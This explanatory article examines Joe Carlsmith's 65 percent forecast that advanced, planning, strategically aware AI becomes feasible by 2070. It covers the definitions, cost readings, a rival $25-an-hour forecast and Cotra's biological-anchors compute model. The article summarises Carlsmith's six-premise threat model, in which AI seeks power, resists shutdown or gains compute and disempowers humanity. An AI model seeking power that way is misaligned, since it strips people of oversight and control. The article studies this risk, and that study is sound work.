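# The 65 percent forecast that advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible by 2070

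## What does the 65 percent forecast say?

The 65 percent forecast is the first of six premises in an argument that artificial intelligence could end human control over the future. Joe Carlsmith (2021) made the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and gave each premise a probability. He estimated a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand what having power would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power.

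Carlsmith is a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, the risks of advanced AI and other causes. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).) In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalled joining full-time at the start of 2019, when the foundation was setting up a team called Worldview Investigations. The team's job was to examine and write down the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, especially those about AI. It wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow the reasoning without trusting the staff, and either accept it or point to the mistake.

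Someone on the team summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith's colleagues wrote most of the reports on "soon", and his power-seeking report came under "bad". That division of labor helps explain why he spent less than a page defending the 65 percent. His own subject was the danger from such AI, which premises two to five cover.

Carlsmith announced the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2021, in a post titled *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He wrote that its views were his own, not the foundation's, and that they were rough and unstable. He later cut the text to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access book from Oxford University Press. When the book came out, he was about to leave for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

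The argument ends in an existential catastrophe, loosely defined as an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. The premises below all concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith calls the kind of AI described in the first premise "APS systems".

| | Premise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
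| 3 | APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

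Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For example, the 80 percent in the second row is the chance of strong incentives if people already know how to build APS systems and can afford to. The fourth premise also has a probability of 65 percent, but this is a coincidence. The product of all six probabilities is about 5 percent, an estimate that Carlsmith had raised to above 10 percent by May 2022.

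The 65 percent figure is a credence, the term philosophers use for a person's own probability that a claim is true. It means Carlsmith thought the premise a little less than twice as likely to be true as false. He did not derive the figure by counting past cases or from a single model, and he encouraged readers with other forecasts to use their own numbers.

### The three properties

APS stands for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* gave reviewers of the draft this wording of the premise: "By 2070, it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems." The meaning of the premise depends almost entirely on the definition of an APS system, which has a separate test for each of the three properties.

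A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith had in mind tasks like scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. The set need not be long or varied, so an AI system that broke into computer networks better than the best human hackers, but did little else well, could in principle meet this part of the definition.

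The second property is agentic planning, which means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith bases this on ordinary human planning, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The planner uses a model of what different actions would lead to, and picks an action whose results rate highly by the planner's criteria. A machine counts if its internal process is close enough to human planning that people can predict its behavior by assuming it plans this way, and it doesn't have to run any particular algorithm.

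This is a broad test, and Carlsmith listed many things it does not require. A planner need not maximize a mathematical function, have long-term goals, or plan all the time. It can do nothing until someone gives it a task, and it may be able to act on the world only by answering questions.

MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses that model to plan its moves, meets the planning condition. So do the game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith understood them, various self-driving cars. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not meet it, because none of them does anything close to using a model to bring about a result. Carlsmith left some cases open. For example, AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, follows complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not say whether it came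 close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its moves.

It was also unclear in 2021 whether GPT-3, a large model trained to predict human-written text, counted as an agentic planner. A system like it might do something akin to planning as it produces its output, and the output would not directly show whether it had. Carlsmith was firmer that writing out a plan is not enough. A text predictor given an opening line that promises an excellent business plan may go on to produce one, but it would be an agentic planner only if it chose those words in order to promote its objectives. Because the test concerns how a system arrives at its output, a system that only answers questions can pass it, even though one that writes brilliant plans may fail.

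One reviewer thought the test excluded feedforward networks with frozen weights, in which information passes through once, without loops, and the learned settings no longer change. The reviewer defined planning as using simulated experience to improve a policy, the system's overall rule for turning inputs into actions. A frozen network cannot improve its policy, so by this definition it cannot plan. Carlsmith replied on the Open Philanthropy form that he was concerned with decisions in particular cases. For him, a frozen network is planning if it models what several actions would lead to and chooses among them on that basis, even if its policy never changes. His reading includes more systems and fits human planning better, since a person can plan a trip without getting better at planning trips.

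The third property is strategic awareness. A system has it if the models it plans with can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Carlsmith acknowledged that this comes in degrees. As a rough test, he suggested that a strategically aware system could predict as well as a human what would happen if it resisted shutdown or gained more computing power, and would use that knowledge when planning.

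AlphaGo is not strategically aware, because its models cover only the game of Go. MuZero is not either, because its models cover only board games and Atari video games. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars also don't qualify, because he understood them to combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions of behavior on the road, though he said he had not investigated this. A successor to GPT-3 with a rich model of human society would not qualify unless it used that model to make plans.

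Carlsmith chose planning and awareness because his later premises depend on them. If a system models the world to achieve something, and its models include the effects of having power, it can notice that power would help. The reviewer responded with the example of a human couch potato, who considers going to the gym but decides to stay in and play video games. This person plans and knows what money and influence are for, yet threatens nobody. Carlsmith agreed on the Open Philanthropy form that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner. But the couch potato lacks advanced capability, and Carlsmith was worried about systems that have all three properties.

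### How high the bar is

Several choices in the definition make the premise easier or harder to satisfy, so a reader who misses them could misjudge the 65 percent forecast.

Carlsmith allowed an APS system to consist of many smaller interacting systems, even if some or all of them do no planning themselves, which makes the definition easier to meet. The reviewer pointed out that this allowance is almost unavoidable, since no individual does most of the relevant tasks. Developing the International Space Station, for example, takes thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software. But the reviewer also suspected that a loose network of thousands of models might behave quite differently from one large model, and proposed a definition that would exclude the network. Carlsmith partly agreed. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicts its behavior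 as if it were a very big human will often be wrong. He still hesitated to narrow the definition, because he did not want people to conclude that AI will be modular and that his concerns therefore don't apply.

The forecast also requires that the system, whatever it consists of, be able to automate the tasks almost fully, which makes the standard harder to meet. A tool that outperforms every scientist at one step of an experiment but leaves the other steps to people has not automated scientific research. This requirement excludes much of the AI that looks superhuman, because it automates only part of a task.

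The definition also measures capability against "today's world", meaning the world of 2021. Carlsmith explained why when the reviewer suggested a neater test, which would count a system as APS if it can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this test would include systems that can work out such plans but don't use them to pursue any objective. It would also make the definition depend on how well defended the world is. Suppose that by 2050 every bank and power grid has AI defenders, and an AI hacker that could have caused havoc in 2021 can't get past them. Under Carlsmith's definition, that hacker still has advanced capability because it is measured against the world of 2021.

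Carlsmith generally erred toward including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He wanted a capability threshold that was necessary for danger, and accepted that it would not be sufficient. He had never heard of a threshold that was both, and doubted that one exists. A low threshold makes the first premise more likely to be true but leaves more for the later premises to establish, since some systems that meet it could never disempower anyone. In a comment beneath *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called this timelines premise "fairly weak". He meant weak in the logical sense, that it assumes so little that few AI catastrophe scenarios would happen without it.

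Carlsmith preferred the precision of a stricter threshold, at which unaided machines can do "roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers". This threshold covers roughly all tasks, while the APS definition needs only some powerful ones, and it also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Carlsmith did not use it for the premise because he thought the dangers could arise before machines got that far. The 65 percent forecast is therefore for the easier milestone, and the probability of reaching the stricter one by 2070 should be lower.

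Carlsmith avoided two better-known terms that are common in AI forecasting, transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition he took from his colleague Holden Karnofsky. AI that disempowered all humans would certainly meet it. But the definition describes an effect on the world, and Carlsmith wanted to describe the machines that might cause that effect, so that he could then ask how likely it was. AGI has too many definitions. Some people mean an AI system about as intelligent as a human, others mean the ability to learn as humans do, and sometimes, he remarked, the speaker just means "you know, the big AI thing". Forecasts of transformative AI or AGI are evidence about APS systems, but those terms can mean something quite different.

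Many such forecasts, including one that Carlsmith relied on, measure progress by the amount of computation. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings until it performs well, and the total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. This total excludes the computation needed to use the finished model. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and twelve are a factor of a trillion.

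### Possible, by 2070

The premise is about what people could build, so it can be true even if nobody builds an APS system, for instance because governments ban such systems or because simpler tools work just as well. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, calls Carlsmith's first premise "Possibility". That is arguably a better name than "Timelines", the label on the reviewers' form, which can lead people to think of the date when such systems arrive in daily life.

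The second premise covers whether anyone wants to build APS systems, and the fourth covers deployment. Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that these systems would be feasible but not wanted. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require agentic planning, and perhaps collections of specialized programs will do most valuable work without it. He gave this sort of outcome a 20 percent chance if APS systems are feasible. Together with the 65 percent forecast, that implies a 13 percent chance that people could build APS systems by 2070 but would have no strong incentive to.

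Carlsmith did not calculate the year 2070. He chose it to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He said much the same in a March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, and called it plausible that this is an "our lifetime" issue. The report's main arguments do not depend on the date, and he noted that a later one would raise his probabilities. The date is a cutoff, not a prediction of when APS systems will become feasible, so the premise is equally true whether they become feasible in 2030 or 2069.

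Carlsmith also warned that he had not stated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and somebody has to rule on whether it did. A judge would have trouble with this premise because Carlsmith never fixed how many powerful tasks are enough, how closely a machine's inner workings must resemble planning, or how well it must understand power. He conceded in a footnote that two people who argue over the 65 percent may have different things in mind, though one person can still settle on a reading and keep to it through all six premises. He published numbers anyway because he thought the usual alternative, a phrase like "significant risk", communicates less and makes disagreement harder to locate, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

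## What does "financially feasible" require?

For the first premise to be true, APS systems must be financially feasible to build as well as technically possible. Carlsmith used the phrase in his abstract, in his section on timelines and beside the 65 percent itself, but he never defined it or attached a price to it. Readers can take it in at least four ways:

- Somebody could pay. At least one company or government has the money to train an APS system, or could raise it.
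- Somebody would pay. At least one of those who could afford the system also thinks it is worth the money.
- The system is cheap enough to run. After training it, people can afford to use it for real work and not just for a demonstration.
- The system is cheaper than people. It does its tasks for less than the humans who do them now.

Imagine an AI system that breaks into computer networks better than any human hacker. Training it costs $30 billion, which several companies and governments could raise. Running one copy costs $3,000 an hour, ten times the $300 a human expert would charge for the same amount of work. A software firm that only wanted to test its own products would not pay that much, but an intelligence agency might, since one break-in to a rival's military network could be worth more to it than the total cost. The agency could run ten copies day and night for about $263 million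 a year. Ten thousand copies would cost $263 billion a year, which hardly anyone could afford.

That last comparison depends on whether cost is measured per hour or per task. An APS system outperforms the best humans by definition, and it may also be much faster. If the invented system took one hour to do a job that takes the expert twenty, the job would cost $3,000 with the system and $6,000 with the expert, even though the system costs ten times as much per hour.

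Carlsmith's wording favors the looser readings. He asked whether people will be able to "build" or "develop" APS systems, which suggests he meant the cost of creating them more than the cost of using them. In discussing deployment, he imagined that some actors would be able to create APS systems first and that more would follow, which requires only one developer with enough money at the start. He also left the stricter "more cheaply" threshold out of the premise, so APS systems do not have to be cheaper than people.

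His evidence is less consistent. The compute-based model he cited includes an assumption about how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. In the survey he cited, AI experts estimated when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". He drew on both forecasts for a single number, though they concern different kinds of affordability.

"Financially feasible" is probably best read to mean that some developer could pay to train an APS system and then run it long enough to do the powerful tasks in the definition. Some running cost has to count, because a system that nobody can afford to run can't outperform anyone. Running cost matters more in the later premises. Carlsmith listed computing resources among the things that could help an AI system gain power, since they would let it run many copies of itself, and this would be harder if each copy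 cost $3,000 an hour than if it cost $3.

### Cost and incentives

Anyone who wants Carlsmith's six numbers to reflect the risk that APS systems turn out too expensive to be worthwhile has to count it in the first premise. The second premise is about incentives, but Carlsmith began that part of the argument by assuming strong incentives to automate powerful tasks in general. Most of his 20 percent doubt there concerns whether automating those tasks would involve planning and strategic awareness.

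Whether anyone can afford APS systems at all is a question for the first premise, but their cost compared with other kinds of AI matters to the second. Carlsmith gave the example of a world where people will pay a lot for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood. He would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would like fire-resistant ones just as much or more. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build APS systems because they are the cheapest way to automate research, even if no customer ever asked for a machine that understands power.

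If "financially feasible" means that somebody would pay for an APS system, the first premise overlaps with the second, because a developer willing to spend $30 billion on such a system plainly has an incentive to build one. Carlsmith gives the two premises probabilities of 65 and 80 percent, which multiply to 52 percent. If the 65 percent already accounts for the chance that nobody would pay, then part of the 20 percent doubt in the second premise counts that chance again, and the combined figure should be higher than 52 percent.

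The opposite case, in which developers can afford an APS system but have no strong reason to want one, is easier to separate. Carlsmith mentioned in a footnote that people might build such systems anyway, for example out of scientific curiosity. People can fund a $10 million project out of curiosity, but they would rarely spend $30 billion for that reason alone.

### A price of $25 an hour

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, avoided the ambiguity by naming a price. It asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as computer programs that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they gave this a 40 percent chance by 2070 and gave the first premise an 80 percent chance.

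Price doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AGI definition also covers every job, while an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks. Carlsmith noted that the two answers are technically compatible, but he left open whether the definitions justify so large a difference. Forecasts can also differ when the definition is fixed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a separate tournament gave a similar milestone only a 13 percent chance by 2070. That milestone was cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation by other means.

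Twenty-five dollars is also an odd threshold for an APS system. The best scientists, engineers and strategists cost far more than that, so a system could cost more than $25 and still be much cheaper than the people it outperforms.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same price in a much more detailed forecast. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI, which defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They interpreted this as at most $25 an hour, including the cost of running the model, any robot body it needs, and a share of the training cost. They deliberately chose a generous limit, above what 90 percent of the world's workers earned.

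Their forecast is a chain of ten conditions. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
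| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent. The cost condition has the lowest probability, but even if running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the product would be only about 2.5 percent.

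To reach the 16 percent, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They assumed that an Nvidia H100, then a new AI chip, delivers about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and would rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale. Matching one brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Electricity alone for a million chips would cost about $100,000 an hour. They concluded that the total cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

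They did not expect chips to provide most of that. The computation a dollar buys had been growing by about 27 percent a year, which would multiply it by about 38 over fifteen years. They thought a tenfold improvement was most likely (50 percent), followed by a hundredfold one (40 percent). The rest had to come from software that needed far less computation than a brain. They said they did not know how much it would need, and gave equal probability to ten possibilities, ranging from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation to more than a hundred thousand times a brain's. Combining the two sets of probabilities gave a 16 percent chance that the cost would be below $25 an hour.

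Under the same estimates, raising the price limit to $250 an hour increases the probability from 16 to about 25 percent, and a limit of $2,500 increases it to about 35 percent. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds about ten percentage points because the uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude.

The choice of reading matters most if APS systems first appear shortly before 2070 or start out extremely expensive. At 27 percent a year, the cost of computation takes almost ten years to fall by a factor of ten. If developers built the invented hacking system in 2040, better chips could make it as cheap as the human expert by about 2050, and all four readings would give the same answer well before 2070. If they built it in 2065, better chips alone would not close the cost gap by 2070. A fall of five orders of magnitude at that pace would take about 48 years, from 2023 to 2071, and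 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chip progress to slow.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast of less than 1 percent doesn't contradict Carlsmith's 65 percent, because it has an earlier deadline and requires AI that is cheap, versatile and already deployed at scale. Their examples of what could exist by 2043 without counting as transformative AGI include machines as intelligent as humans but very expensive to train and run. They also thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

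They even argued that price might not matter for some catastrophes, because an AI system would have to design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity only once, making its hourly cost irrelevant. On their own figures, running a brain-sized system for a 40-hour week would have cost between $10 million and $100 million in 2023, which a government could pay for a military breakthrough. Training was the larger obstacle because it would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion. A few governments might conceivably have raised the lower sum, but the higher one is hundreds of times what the whole world produces in a year.

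### Replies to the 16 percent

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Christiano, who had helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, he said he was probably most skeptical of the essay's cost condition. He thought the brain estimate implied that reproducing human abilities would take far more computation than experience suggested. If the estimate were reliable, he argued, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already equaled people on a range of visual tasks.

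Christiano made the same point about driving. If the brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second, driving occupies a tenth of it, and software can get by with a thousandth of the computation a brain uses, a self-driving car would still need 10¹⁶ operations a second. He believed the cars on the road used about 10¹⁴. Anyone who accepted the brain estimate should be shocked if such cars could be made to work at all, so their slow progress could hardly count as separate evidence that good algorithms are hard to find.

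Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not think AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely. Christiano had meanwhile added a note to his comment, conceding that they allowed for software much more efficient than the brain. But he still considered their range too narrow, because it had to cover both their uncertainty about the brain and twenty years of better algorithms. He differed from them about the brain by more than three orders of magnitude, and he thought twenty years of better algorithms often brought a thousandfold gain.

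Christiano also objected to multiplying the probabilities of the conditions together. He argued that if a machine equivalent to a human costs less than $25 an hour to run, then the machine already exists, so the cost condition seems to imply the conclusion by itself. Multiplying it by the other conditions risks counting the same difficulties several times. He added that a surplus in one area can make up for a shortage in another. More efficient software, for example, reduces the number of chips factories have to produce. Sanders replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier ones, so it already accounted for these links.

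The objection has some force. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders let cheap chips compensate for inefficient software within the cost condition, which is how they arrived at 16 percent, but their chain of conditions is less able to represent a world where one very large advance makes several conditions easy at once. Christiano thought automated research could be such an advance, and Sanders called the speed at which AI improves itself his biggest disagreement with Christiano.

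Another commenter rated the cost condition as certain to be met, based on a short calculation. An A100, the chip before the H100, rented for 87 cents an hour, and an AGI might need 32 of them, which comes to $27.84 an hour. That is slightly over the limit. Sanders replied that nobody knew whether 32 chips would be enough. The two sides agreed closely on the price of a chip but disagreed about whether an AGI needs dozens of chips or at least a hundred thousand, which financial data from 2023 could not settle.

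### What companies spent and earned in 2025 and 2026

Spending since then gives much better evidence of how much money AI developers can raise. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centers for AI. That is more than ten times the training cost of the hypothetical hacking system, and more than 40 percent of the lowest training cost that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated in 2023. The companies also use these data centers to serve their customers, so the total is not the price of any one model. It does show that somebody could pay for an APS system that costs tens of billions of dollars to train, though not that an APS system would cost so little.

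The spending is also evidence that somebody would pay, though investors could change their minds. If AI failed to deliver the profits they expect, a crash could make funding scarce for years. That would affect a forecast for 2070 less than one with an earlier deadline, because investors would have decades to return. Even for a deadline of 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a depression derailing AI development at only 5 percent.

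Customers have also been paying more. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 percent. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. The post warns against projecting that pace over a whole year, since it would multiply revenue about eightyfold, to $800 billion. Such growth is good evidence that people find AI systems worth their price, but weaker evidence that the systems are cheap to run, because a company with generous investors can charge less than its costs for a long time.

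Revenue also can't show whether AI is cheaper than people, which depends on the task and on how much of the work the AI does. Suppose it costs $3 to have a model do a physics calculation that would take an expert a day. At $25 an hour, less than any leading physicist would accept, an eight-hour day costs $200, so the model's price is less than 2 percent of the expert's wages. If the expert needed only one hour, the wages would still be more than eight times the model's price.

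This model would be far cheaper than a person for the calculation alone. But physicists also have to decide what is worth calculating and what to do with the result. If a physicist spent a week setting up a problem that the model then solved for $3, nearly all of the cost would still be the physicist's time, and the model would not have automated the research. The $25 definition is harder still to meet because it covers every human job, including those that need a body, so it also depends on the price of robots.

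## How did the compute model reach its forecast?

One of the forecasts behind Carlsmith's 65 percent came from Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could first afford enough computation to train transformative AI (TAI). A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain performs, that helps a forecaster guess how much computation this training would take. Her best guess was a 50 percent chance that a developer could afford the training by about 2052.

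Cotra (2020) announced the report as a draft in a September 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to circulate its key graphs because the report might contain errors and did not represent the foundation's view.

Cotra gave a more precise target than "as big as the industrial revolution" when Filan (2021) interviewed her about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured many copies of one trained model achieving this. A "virtual human", able to do any remote job about as well, quickly and cheaply as a person, would be enough, though something less capable might be too.

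Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others made earlier biological forecasts in the 1990s. They estimated the brain's computing power and expected artificial general intelligence once a computer that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates fell between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts underestimated the cost of finding the right program. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind is of little use without the software, which machine learning developers find by training. In her report, Cotra tried to estimate what that training would cost.

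### The brain's computation

The compute model started from Carlsmith's own 2020 report on the brain. His central estimate was that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to run the brain's "software" at human speed, if somebody already had the software.

The simplest argument for this number starts from the count of synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes a signal roughly once a second. If each signal is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations, the total is around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Neurons also process signals internally, but synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so this internal processing would dominate the total only if it took more than a thousand times as many operations per neuron as a signal takes at a synapse.

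Cotra said the usual objection is that this is too simple for such an impressive organ, and that the brain must be doing a lot of computation it leaves out. Carlsmith looked at many places where that extra computation might occur, talked to experts, and found most of the possibilities not very plausible. His estimate was still uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain was five or six orders of magnitude higher than his.

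Cotra then adjusted the figure, since a transformative model would not be a copy of a brain. It would not need every human ability, which she thought might save one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. An eye is smaller than a camera, sees more detail and takes less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves, but they cost far more to manufacture. She added two orders of magnitude for this inefficiency and arrived at a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second".

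A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second. For a language model, one subjective second passes for every three or four words of text it processes, regardless of its speed.

### From the brain to a training run

A neural network's parameters are the internal settings that training adjusts. In the networks of 2020, the number of parameters rose roughly in proportion to the computation needed to run the network. Cotra extrapolated from this relationship and estimated that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

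Bigger models also need more examples to learn from. She estimated the number of data points as 1,700 × P⁰·⁸, where P is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. The training compute is then a product of three numbers:

**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points**

The horizon length is how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It determines how much experience goes into one data point. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. A program that learns StarCraft only from wins and losses has to play a whole game, perhaps ten minutes, for a single data point. A student who works on a hard mathematics problem and then checks the answer in the back of the book has a horizon of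 an hour. Evolution's horizon is a lifetime, because natural selection depends on whether an animal reproduces.

Cotra applied the formula to learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, which AI could not yet do. She guessed that this would take a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in scale, with about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model would need about 65 billion data points. Multiplying the data points by the horizon and the FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the price she assumed for 2020, training would cost about $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much to train such a model.

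### How long is the horizon?

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. All else equal, training with a horizon of one year takes about 30 million times as much compute as training with a horizon of one second.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly machines learned. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. A model that sped up the whole economy would constantly face new jobs and scientific problems, so it would have to learn about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand and thought they would more likely train a model until it developed one. Evolution seems to have produced animals' ability to learn in a similar way, over generations that lasted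 months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two animals learns better, it might take as long to tell which of two models does.

She also gave several reasons why developers might get by with less:

- People can reward a model for steps that usually lead somewhere good. Small children brush their teeth for an adult's approval, long before they could notice any effect on their teeth.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, as people do when they explain a big decision.
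- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it practiced on.
- The long-term part of a task may be easy to learn. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two. Its mediocre grand strategy hardly mattered, because it was so good in close combat.

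A real task mixes short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's sketches, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of what remains goes to the next-longest skills, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Nobody in 2020 had evidence to choose between those shares, and Cotra wrote that different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement among the people she talked to.

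### Six anchors and their weights

Because of this uncertainty, Cotra split the range into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three other anchors and weighted each hypothesis by her probability that it describes the least computation that would suffice. The requirements below assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
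|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
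| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because AI models needed much more experience than people. The language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on text that would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. The rest of the increase came from a correction that she applied to every anchor.

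The correction accounted for the fact that no one had yet trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a transformative model were that cheap, some company would surely have trained one already. Cotra therefore gave requirements below 10²³ FLOP a probability of practically zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others.

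For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals perform per second. She assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the typical one was something like a tiny worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that this counts the brains but leaves out the world they evolved in, which a developer would also have to simulate. Cotra had considered the computation environments would need. She observed that programs which play video games take about as much computation as the games themselves, and she did not expect environments to need more computation than the brains.

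The genome anchor lies between these extremes. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far less than a full description of a brain, so evolution in effect searched for a compact recipe for building one, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra was skeptical, partly because of the video game example. If a mouse's genome set the number of parameters, a model that could quickly learn new games should have cost less than $3 million to train, but nobody had built one.

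She regarded the long-horizon network as a conservative default. It uses familiar architectures and ordinary scaling, with no shortcut for learning long-term skills. She thought there was about an 80 percent chance that this network, or one that takes less compute to train, would be enough, and said she could see how somebody might put the chance as low as a third.

The last 10 percent is for the chance that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. Cotra thought 25 percent was defensible here, but she could not see a case for 50. AlphaStar's training used less computation than all those ancestral worms performed in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, but it was clearly more capable.

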